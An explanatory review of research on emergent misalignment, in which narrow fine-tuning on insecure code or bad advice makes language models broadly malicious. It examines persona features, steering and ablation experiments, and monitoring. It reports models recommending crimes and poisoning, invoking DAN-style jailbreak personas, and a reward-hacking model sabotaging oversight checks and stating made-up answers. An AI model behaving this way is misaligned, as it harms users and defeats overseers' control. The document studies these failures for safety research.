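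The parts of a model that are necessary for a behaviour need not be sufficient for it, even in a very simple mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace" together. The behaviour breaks if the word inputs, an attention head or a later neuron is corrupted, so all of them are necessary. But when everything is corrupted, only the neuron can restore the behaviour by itself, because the circuit needs information about both words and the neuron combines it.

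Drake and Eberstadt report a case of the opposite kind. They built a persona vector in the original Qwen2.5-32B chat model, without using any answers from misaligned fine-tunes. Adding it to that model raised misaligned answers to 11.5%. But when they removed it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers did not fall; it was about 21% before and 27% after. Removing a direction taken from the fine-tuned model's own answers lowered the rate to about 10%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the persona vector had its best result at the last layer, where ablation acts directly on the output. On this evidence, though, the model can become misaligned in more than one way, and this fine-tune does not depend on the persona vector, even though adding that vector can produce the behaviour.

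Passing both tests is much stronger evidence than passing only one, but it applies only to the layer, prompts and kind of intervention tested. Joshi and colleagues would accept the conclusion that intervening at this point changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that this point is the mechanism, because other places in the model might pass the same tests.

### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change what it writes, so the standard control for steering is a random vector of the same norm (length) as the one being tested. But this is a fairly weak control. Shih and colleagues also tested vectors of the same length built from other tasks or from average activation differences. In Llama, none of them came close to the real steering vector's effect. In Qwen, a random vector had about a third of the real one's effect, but three of the structured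 vectors had at least as much effect as the real one, so the random control alone would have made the result look specific to the task.

When SAE features are removed, the random controls should instead be matched on activity, since removing a rarely active feature does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares its chosen features with random ones that are active about as often and as strongly. In one task, removing nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched ones left it at 93.6% on average. Vetter and colleagues drew their random features from the 200 that had shifted most, which tests whether choosing by description improves on choosing by size of shift alone. Choosing by description did better, though most of the chosen features still failed to produce misalignment.

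Matched datasets of correct answers are as useful here as in experiments on outputs. Training on any medical dialogue will move a model's activations, and a benign fine-tune on good medical advice shows how much of the shift comes from that. Suppose a benign fine-tune moved the two-number model from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.3). The harmful model at (1.2, 1.1) would then differ from the benign one by exactly $v$, and the puzzling remainder would be the ordinary effect of the subject matter. This is why Vetter and colleagues subtract the benign fine-tune rather than the original model when they rank features. A control also provides a baseline for cosines. Blank and colleagues trained models on number sequences from a teacher without any special preference, and the resulting shifts still had a cosine of about 0.1 with the vectors for particular preferences. In that setting, a cosine of 0.1 in a suspect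 model would therefore be little evidence of a preference.

Finally, researchers limit how much incoherent output they will accept. Graders may mark some of a steered model's gibberish as harmful, and an ablated model that can no longer form sentences will also stop giving harmful advice. Wang and colleagues, and later Vetter and colleagues, use the strongest steering that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The limit can change the reported result considerably. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from their medical-advice model at every layer, misaligned answers fell to 3.1%, compared with about 10% when they removed it from a narrow band of layers. But removing it at every layer also made the model less coherent, so some of the extra improvement may come from damage to the model.

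## Why did training GPT-4o on insecure code make it malicious elsewhere?

Researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI found emergent misalignment by accident. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were testing whether fine-tuned models can describe their own new behaviors, one of which was writing insecure code, which they had trained GPT-4o to do. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the resulting model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so the researchers asked it about other subjects. It praised the Nazis and suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

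Betley and colleagues reported this in February 2025, and a journal version followed in *Nature* in January 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI published a study of the effect in GPT-4o, this time with access to the activations. That study is the main case of a developer testing an outside finding on the same closed model.

### The finding through the API

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for some simple Python, such as a function that copies a file, and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was 5.9% on a larger set of questions. Answers to the same question could vary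 from a normal reply to a call to enslave humanity.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the result by training GPT-4o on insecure code. Misalignment increased on all six of the paper's tests. The largest increase was 23 percentage points, on deception, and the increase on the paper's own alignment benchmark was 13 points.

Evans describes three comparison models in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper. One was trained on secure code and showed no misalignment, so learning to code was not the cause. Another was trained on examples in which the user asks for insecure code and gives a reason, such as a lesson on security, and it showed almost no misalignment either. This is probably the most informative control, because the model still learns to write vulnerable code, but for a user who wants it. That suggests the misalignment comes from training the model to deceive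 or sabotage someone.

The last comparison was with a jailbroken model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It rarely gave malicious answers to neutral questions. The insecure-code model often did, but it refused most harmful requests, including one for a napalm recipe.

The researchers also varied the model and the question format. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 a stronger one. GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. All the models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers formatted questions like the coding prompts from training. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, also became misaligned, but this showed only with the coding format, because otherwise they answered every question with code.

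Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code also caused misalignment. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another model on the sequences without the instruction. Some of the numbers had negative associations, such as 666 and 911. The second model gave misaligned answers, but only when the question resembled the training prompts.

### Explanations nobody could check from outside

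Evans sketches an explanation in the talk. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-behaved one to slip a vulnerability into a beginner's code, so each training step can make the insecure code more probable by making the assistant slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious only when coding would fit the training data just as well, and the stronger effect in the coding format suggests that the model partly learns this narrower behaviour. But all the examples show bad behaviour, so none of them trains the model not to be malicious in general.

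The researchers could check part of this without looking inside the model. They found that misaligned answers and insecure code both become more common gradually during training, and that models trained on insecure code diverge early from those trained on secure code. Both findings fit the explanation. However, "slightly more malicious" describes something inside the model that can't be measured through an API. Evans told Quanta Magazine that the team did not think it had a full explanation.

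*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports a replication on GPT-4o through the same API but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that fine-tuning broke the controls that developers had added to the underlying text predictor, which then went back to its default behaviour. This version of the erosion explanation is hard to reconcile with the napalm refusal, since a model without its controls should have complied, and with the base models, which had no such controls to break. Fine-tuning might still damage some controls and leave refusals intact, but testing that would require looking at what changed inside the model.

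### The same effect in OpenAI's hands

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) first reproduced the effect. They used the coding prompts of Betley and colleagues but had GPT-4o write new secure and insecure answers. They also updated all of the model's weights, which the fine-tuning API may not do. Their measure of misalignment was stricter, too. A GPT-4o grader judged answers to 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wanting more power didn't count if the question invited it ("If you were ruler of the world...").

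The insecure-code model scored 17.7% on this measure, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, although full fine-tuning had almost eliminated it in Drake and Eberstadt's Qwen experiments.

Training on bad advice caused misalignment much more effectively than training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one subtly wrong answer, someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna is told that taking a daily aspirin beforehand will help, although aspirin makes bleeding worse. Models trained on wrong advice mostly scored around 60% for misalignment, whatever the subject. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, describes a model trained on wrong advice about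 car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score for code to two differences. They generated that data differently, and the model tended to answer ordinary questions with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

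All these models had learned by imitating text. The wrong answers they were trained on came from a model instructed to be wrong, so the text might carry traces of a malicious author that the fine-tuned models simply copied. Reinforcement learning avoids this, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Wang and colleagues used it to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. The model became misaligned in several subjects, although it failed to learn its task in the run on health advice. They argue that since each score carries so little information, general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

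With reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training had made no real difference when GPT-4o learned from written examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, since a model can only be rewarded for behaviour it already shows occasionally.

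o3-mini's reasoning also contained a clue. Before this training it often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes took on another one, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. In one case the model was listing ways to make money, reasoned that it could portray ChatGPT as DAN, and went on to recommend ransomware and theft. Models that had learned to give wrong advice mentioned such characters more often than models that had learned to give correct advice, but still in fewer than one in ten chains of reasoning. A written chain of reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so this is only suggestive.

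### A villain among the features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. Using the model-diffing procedure from the previous section, they identified the ten SAE features that could make the original model most misaligned. The features are numbered by how much they rose, with #1 rising the most. Steering with feature #10 made 57% of the original model's answers misaligned, by far the largest effect of the ten.

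Wang and colleagues call feature #10 the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as a conversation in which two German servicemen in the Second World War joke about firing on mansions and on a crowd in a market square. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. The steered model's answers read like a comic-book villain's.

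The next three features all relate to sarcasm. Steering with #89, which is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, made 43% of answers misaligned, compared with 38% for #31 (sarcasm and satire) and 23% for #55 (sarcastic characters in fiction). The other six features had weaker effects, from 15% down to 6%, and include one for sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. The link between sarcasm and malice makes sense given the training data, because an assistant that tells people never to see a doctor sounds a lot like a satirist.

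Feature #10 became more active in every misaligned model and perfectly separated those models from the ones trained on correct answers, even when the researchers measured it on a single prompt. That result was partly to be expected, since they had selected the features using the models trained on insecure code and obviously wrong advice. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because the researchers hadn't used them to select features, and feature #10 also separated these from the models trained on correct answers.

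Steering the misaligned models away from feature #10 made them less malicious. It almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model, but the model trained on wrong legal advice kept some. The feature therefore passes versions of both tests from the previous section, but neither result is entirely clean. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because answers sometimes become incoherent or break off at the strengths needed to produce misalignment. Steering away from the feature also subtracts a fixed amount instead of restoring the original value, so it might suppress malice that had another cause.

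### The proposed mechanism, step by step

The persona explanation that Wang and colleagues propose is the amplification explanation from the first section with more of the steps filled in:

1. **While learning to predict text, the model learns to represent many kinds of characters, including malicious ones.** Partly tested. The SAE had learned feature #10 from the base model, and steering the original GPT-4o with it produces malice, so the representation existed before fine-tuning. That villains in the training text put it there is an inference from the passages on which it is active.
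2. **A malicious character is more likely to give the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data, so turning it up lowers the loss.** Tested for advice.
3. **Fine-tuning therefore turns it up.** The rise is well documented, but no experiment showed that the lower loss is what causes it.
4. **The character is then active in conversations about other subjects.** Observed, since the measured rise is on the 44 evaluation questions. Why it doesn't stay confined to the training subject is untested.
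5. **The active character produces malicious answers.** Tested by steering in both directions, with the reservations above.

To test step 2, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with feature #10, without any fine-tuning, and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. The change in loss also predicted fairly well whether an example contained wrong advice, scoring 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 on dataset averages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This partly addresses the worry about blunt steering, because the test connects the feature to the training objective and does not depend on grading strange answers.

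It shows that turning up the feature would help the model fit the data, but many other changes would too. A more direct test of step 3 would hold the feature at its original level throughout training and check whether misalignment still appeared. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the feature.

For step 4, Evans suggests that nothing in the data counteracts the misalignment. This is plausible, and it may be why adding correct examples reduces misalignment. But OpenAI's experiments kept the dataset size fixed, so adding correct examples also meant including fewer wrong ones. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of more correct examples from the effect of fewer wrong ones.

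### What the toxic persona leaves out

Feature #10 accounts for some kinds of misbehaviour far better than others. Wang and colleagues tested the models on a broader set of 179 prompts and compared the results with those of the original model steered by single features. These are some of the rates, in per cent:

| Behaviour | Steered with #10 (toxic persona) | Steered with #31 (sarcasm/satire) | Trained on subtly wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code | Original GPT-4o |
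|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 38 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Recommending illegal actions | 54 | 43 | 84 | 14 | 0 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 59 | 92 | 22 | 1 |
| Inventing facts | 16 | 81 | 100 | 68 | 0 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 22 | 83 | 12 | 0 |

By overall misalignment, steering with feature #10 looks like a near-perfect imitation of the health-advice model. The last row is very different. The health-advice model got facts wrong 83% of the time, and the steered model never did. A model that has practised giving wrong answers about health and then gives wrong answers about everything looks like a case of leakage, the explanation in which a narrow rule spills over. So amplification may explain the malice in these models while something closer to leakage explains the errors. (Inventing facts is weaker evidence for either, since it became more common after any fine-tuning,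 including on correct answers.)

None of the other features matched any model's full pattern either, but combinations of features explain some of the differences between models. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and feature #55, for sarcasm in fiction, was more active in them. Steering with this feature also increases absurd answers more than steering with any of the others. But the comparison between models used one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

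The original analysis also considered only features whose activation had risen. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues added an appendix on the 1,000 whose activation had fallen most, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) gives more detail. Several of these features relate to answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most, #−1, is active on explanatory writing that sounds like ChatGPT, and most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Turning it back up in the misaligned models reduced misalignment to below 1% in all of them without making them incoherent.

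This makes the erosion explanation somewhat more plausible again, since bad advice does seem to weaken the character that developers had trained the model to play. But that weakening is probably not enough to cause the malice. OpenAI found that steering the original model away from many of these features did little to make it misaligned. When it used GPT-5 to describe the effect of steering away from #−1, GPT-5 called the answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". This evidence suggests that the toxic persona drives the misbehaviour, the assistant persona restrains it, and fine-tuning on bad advice changes both.

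Suppressing misalignment by steering is weak evidence of what caused it. Steering with #−1, a helpful-assistant feature, stops the misalignment more thoroughly than steering away from the toxic persona does, but a helpful assistant is not a plausible cause of it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because they selected the assistant features for suppressing misalignment and the toxic ones for producing it.

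### Activations that moved before the score did

Even if the explanation is incomplete, monitoring the feature it identifies can give developers a warning before the standard questions do. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, feature #10 had already risen substantially for both code and health advice. The misalignment score on the standard questions was still zero for code and within a fraction of a percentage point of zero for health advice. It did not clearly rise until about 25% of the examples were bad for health advice and about 75% for code.

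Feature #10 was also a warning sign in a model that had learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that pass their tests dishonestly, for instance by modifying or skipping them. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The resulting model scored 0% on the misalignment questions, but feature #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. The feature was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

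The model did misbehave more than the honest model. In scenarios where it could remove a safety check to finish a task more efficiently, it sabotaged oversight 45.7% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the honest model. When a question required a tool it didn't have, it confidently stated an answer anyway 17.8% of the time, compared with 6.6%. Feature #10 may not have caused all of this, because steering the original model with it increased sabotage but not false answers when a tool was missing. Steering with a different feature, most active on conversations in which one character deceives another, did increase those answers.

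In both cases, the activations changed before the results of one particular test did, but the models may already have been misbehaving in ways that test missed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and good data can look aligned on the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the system prompt is about coding. Better questions might therefore have revealed the problem as early as feature #10 did, but with the feature the developer does not have to guess which questions to ask.

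Feature #10 can also miss misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data, including code with real vulnerabilities, some of the models gave answers that the grader called misaligned, even though feature #10 was not very active. These models were also slightly incoherent, and many of the answers were borderline, such as a suggestion to pee on the lawn every morning to keep a neighbour off it. Wang and colleagues suspect a separate effect, in which training on text unlike the model's own slightly damages the model. If so, the feature's low activation was correct, but most of the evidence for the toxic persona then comes from synthetic data.

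### Undoing it with 120 examples

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model further on secure code, four examples at a time. Its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 4.1% after 10 steps and to 0.1% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. The remaining 0.1% was due to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 steps.

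The persona explanation predicts this. If one character is behind misbehaviour in many subjects, good examples in any of them should help to weaken it. The activations mostly support this explanation, since feature #10 became less active as the score fell.

But after training on health advice it did not fall to its original level, and that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On the broader set of prompts, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while those from the same subject do more to reverse the original training. They claim only that this kind of misalignment responds to light retraining, which leaves open whether a score near zero means the problem is gone.

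They are similarly cautious about the method. Besides the conditions from the previous section (a known behaviour, questions that bring it out and a brief fine-tune), they had a misbehaviour that a grader could easily recognise. Because the data was so narrow and the misbehaviour so glaring, the representations behind it were probably among those that changed most. In a longer and more varied training run, a feature like #10 could be much harder to pick out from the other changes.

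## Does the persona explanation hold in open-weight models?

OpenAI's internal evidence for the persona explanation comes from GPT-4o. If models learn to represent malicious characters during pretraining, when they first learn to predict text, then open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma should have features similar to GPT-4o's feature #10.

### The first replication

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were already looking for such features in May 2025, but dropped the project when they learned of OpenAI's similar work. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. They also trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the activations of the original chat models, and later released the SAEs.

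To find what had changed, they measured the drift at the last token before the reply and kept the 200 features whose directions best matched it. They then steered with each feature on 32 two-option questions and measured how far the probability of the harmful option moved. This test takes little compute, but a feature that merely favours answer "A" can also score well.

Several of the features look similar to ones already described. One in Llama is most active on "DAN" jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it produced plans for a nuclear meltdown. Others activate on psychological manipulation and on requests for the opposite of a normal answer. Qwen has features for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron. Setting ten of these features to zero at a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer in both models, though some remained.

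Many of the same features also rose, though less, in the control model, which was trained on *good* medical advice. Arditi suggested, with very low confidence, that the original chat models suppress these features so strongly that any fine-tuning raises them a little, which would be a mild form of erosion.

### Four models and 126 features

Vetter and colleagues reused these SAEs and added existing ones for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained each of the four models with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on harmless answers to the same kinds of questions, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

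They then steered well-behaved models with the features they had chosen by description:

| Model | Misaligned after harmful training | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned when steered with the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 25 | 5 | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 29 | 9 | 62% |

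The 62% comes from a feature that, much like feature #10, is most active on attempts to jailbreak a model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. The steered model describes itself as a harmful assistant and proposes cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they are hypothetical. This feature is an outlier even within Gemma 3, where the next best feature reached 12.5%.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had shifted most. At its most effective strength, the average random feature made 0.06% of answers misaligned in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. The chosen features averaged 4.6% in Gemma 2, 2.2% in Llama and 3.3% in Qwen. They report no such control for Gemma 3, the source of the 62% figure. But 20 of the 29 features they chose for that model did not cause misalignment, so not just any steering produces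 it.

The successful features produce several kinds of villain. In response to the same question, Gemma 2's three strongest features produced megalomania, strict rules about gender roles and calls for mass mobilisation. Most of the successful features share a theme of pursuing power and control. This fits a looser version of the persona explanation, in which training can strengthen any of several unpleasant characters.

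Steering the misaligned models back toward alignment gave mixed results. Subtracting the 62% feature lowered misalignment from 35% to 5% in the Gemma 3 model trained on medical answers, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal answers. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it, although subtracting Gemma 2's megalomania feature brought misalignment close to 1% for every training subject. Adding features that harmful training had suppressed was similarly effective. For example, adding a feature that is active when the assistant states its role cut misalignment in Llama's medical model from 23% to under 2%. OpenAI had found the same with its "assistant persona" feature in GPT-4o.

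The percentages are only roughly comparable across studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that results depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, and Vetter and colleagues used a different scoring rule from OpenAI's. Their comparisons within a model are more reliable because the judge and thresholds stay the same.

### A large change can have a small effect

Only 25 of the 126 chosen features, about a fifth, caused misalignment, and how much a feature had shifted did not predict how well it worked. To see how this can happen, suppose that small changes in features have roughly additive effects on behaviour. Then the contribution of feature $i$ is approximately

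$$\text{effect}_i \approx s_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much its activation rose during fine-tuning and $s_i$ is how much the misalignment rate changes per unit of activation. If one feature rises by 5 units and adds 0.1 percentage points per unit, it contributes half a point. Another that rises by only 0.5 but adds 8 points per unit contributes 4. A list of changed features ranks them by $\Delta_i$ alone, so the first would come out far ahead.

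Such lists also contain many irrelevant entries. Most of the 200 features that rose or fell most in Vetter and colleagues' models concerned things like conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens. The 62% feature ranked only 87th, 92nd and 120th among the features that rose in the three Gemma 3 models. A feature for sarcastic asides ranked higher, between 24th and 32nd, but steering with it produced just 11% misalignment. Someone who read down the list and stopped at the first plausible feature could easily have chosen the wrong explanation.

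Steering alone can also mislead, because it tests $s_i$ but not $\Delta_i$. Turning up a Gemma 3 feature for arguments in favour of lethal force made 12.5% of answers misaligned. But training on harmful security answers had turned this feature down, so an increase in the feature can't explain that model's misalignment.

Calling the successful features personas is also somewhat circular. Vetter and colleagues preferred features whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, so unsurprisingly the successful ones are about those things. The random control lessens this concern because it suggests that few of the features they passed over would have worked. OpenAI avoided the problem by steering first and reading the descriptions afterwards, and still found a toxic persona.

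### Tracking one trait across many fine-tunes

For persona vectors, by contrast, the size of the shift does predict behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises a study led by Chen in which researchers built vectors for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts. They took the same Qwen and Llama models as Arditi and Chen and fine-tuned them on various datasets meant to bring out these traits. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more the model showed that trait. The correlation was strong for both intended and unintended changes.

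This is consistent with Vetter and colleagues' findings. They compared many features within a model, and each feature has its own $s_i$. Chen and colleagues followed one direction through many fine-tunes of the same model, where $s$ stays roughly constant, so a larger shift should mean a larger effect. A shift along a persona vector can therefore indicate the size of a behavioural change, once steering has shown that the vector affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues had already done this check.

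The vectors also predicted the shift before any training took place. For each training prompt $x$, take the dataset's answer $y$ and the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original model would have given. The projection difference is the average gap between the two along the trait's vector $v$:

$$\text{projection difference} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(x, y) - h(x, \hat{y})\right) \cdot v\right]$$

Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a question about murder might give a high projection even with a decent reply. The difference measures how much more evil, for example, the dataset's answers are than the model's. Training makes the dataset's answers more likely, and moving along $v$ is one way to do that. Datasets with a larger projection difference did produce models that showed more of the trait.

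The method also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples that scored highest for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring samples typically showed less. This held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly displayed the trait. Some high-scoring samples were not obviously bad. For example, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector.

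For the persona explanation, this is good evidence that fine-tuning moves models along directions that existed beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the movement along any one vector causes the behaviour. According to Anthropic, a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to inventing facts all at once. When traits rise together, each vector will correlate with behaviour that another one may be causing. Steering against a vector after training did reverse the changes, which helps, but it also made the models less capable. (The same study tried adding the vector during training instead, as a kind of vaccine.)

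### Misalignment without any retraining

If fine-tuning works by shifting activations, adding the shift to the original model should make it misbehave. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tried this on six open models. They fine-tuned each one on insecure code, averaged the change in its activations on coding prompts, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of this average to the original model's activations at a few layers. They then counted coherent, harmful answers to harmful requests.

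For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate depended heavily on $\alpha$:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

The zero at the bottom is not evidence of safety, because only 4 of the 313 answers at that strength were coherent enough to count. The average coherence score had fallen from 94 to 4 out of 100. Anyone who tested only $\alpha$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 5 would have concluded that the vector was harmless.

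The top row matters more for explaining fine-tuning, because $\alpha$ = 1 is the size of the shift that fine-tuning caused. At that strength, the original model gave one harmful answer in 313, whereas the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. So the average shift at those layers does not reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, perhaps because the shift on harmful requests differs from the shift on coding prompts, or because other layers matter.

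Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite mismatch. On the same benchmark, fine-tuning slightly lowered its rate of harmful answers, from 2.2% to 0.6%, but steering by adding three times the shift raised the rate to 20%.

Cao and colleagues found no comparable increase with vectors from models trained on secure code, so the direction is not arbitrary. But their test measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code refused most such requests. I think the result is evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind a direction that can break a model's safeguards, and only indirect evidence of a villainous persona.

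Steering can also be used to repair a fine-tuned model. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a probe to separate honest from dishonest answers by the original Llama-3.3-70B in 50 scenarios where it had to admit a mistake or was told to hide it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and used two methods to correct its activations as it wrote. Both methods acted when a token's projection onto the honesty direction fell below the probe's threshold. One moved the projection to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflected it across the threshold, so that projections far below the threshold moved furthest.

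| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial advice | 41% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned, moved to target | 24% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned, reflected | 21% | 75% |

Honesty rose well above its original level, but at least half of the misalignment remained. Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had left the honesty direction intact, since a vector from the original model still worked on the misaligned one. That seems right. The result also suggests that dishonesty and malice are partly separate in this model. If a single character produced both, correcting its lying this strongly should have reduced the malice more, although a malicious character can also be honest.

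General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the improvement, at least with the second method, reflection. Reflection lowered the original model's score on a broad knowledge test by about 3 points, compared with 16 for moving tokens to the target.

### The same pattern in a model without characters

Some of the evidence for personas might turn up in any network that learns several related tasks. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial setting where this is easy to check. A small GPT-2 model reads sequences of made-up symbols and answers according to a rule. In one task, the "aligned" answer is the last item and the "misaligned" answer is the first. Neither answer is harmful, and the training data contain no people.

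The researchers trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, then trained it for ten steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. A domain is a set of items and the order in which they tend to occur. Misaligned answers to that task rose to between 84% and 93% in all five domains. They also became much more common in tasks with a similar rule, but barely increased in one with a very different rule. This broad generalisation from narrow data looks like leakage.

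A single direction also partly controlled the behaviour. Adding five times the natural shift to the aligned model lowered its aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting three times the shift from the misaligned model only reduced misaligned answers from 42% to 32%. So a direction that can cause a behaviour and partly reverse it is not, by itself, evidence of a persona. But the toy model can't reproduce the content of the features in real models, which respond to jailbreaks and villains in text unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

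Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They fine-tuned three open models on harmful answers in one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. The plain persona explanation doesn't predict this, because a model with a villainous persona should behave like a villain in any task. Part of the reason may be that a summary leaves less room for coherent malice than advice does, and prompts that left more room did bring out more misalignment. Good examples of almost any task brought misalignment close to zero, much as health advice had repaired OpenAI's insecure-code model.

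### Where the villains come from

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions form, using published snapshots from throughout the training of OLMo-3-7B. The researchers could extract working persona vectors after just 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vectors from these early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model, even though the directions kept changing considerably. Later training to prefer better answers made evil harder to bring out by steering but did not remove the direction.

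A direction for evil exists in the model long before anyone fine-tunes it on bad advice. But a given fine-tune doesn't necessarily use that direction. Drake and Eberstadt's medical-advice model stayed misaligned without its original persona vector.

To find out what kind of text models might learn such features from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their models and ranked the documents by average activation for each of 23 misalignment features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, many from fan sites, and accounts of coercion and domination. For the sarcasm features, the top documents covered a wide range of topics and shared only a mocking tone. Because the models' training data are not public, the documents came from an open collection of web text that is probably similar. A feature can also be active on a document without having been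 learned from it.

A proper test of the persona explanation would change the pretraining data and measure how much misalignment spreads after fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues did this in an artificial world. When they raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, later fine-tuning on a hard task led to misaligned answers outside that task 15% of the time, up from 7%. For an easy task, the share made little difference. Even the lowest share was substantial, so the experiment can't show whether misalignment would spread in a model that had never seen such answers.

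### Why villain stories weren't enough

If villain stories helped form these features, training on the stories again might increase the features' activation and make the model malicious. Vetter and colleagues found that the first effect usually occurs. After they fine-tuned on the 1,000 documents that activated a feature most, that feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases.

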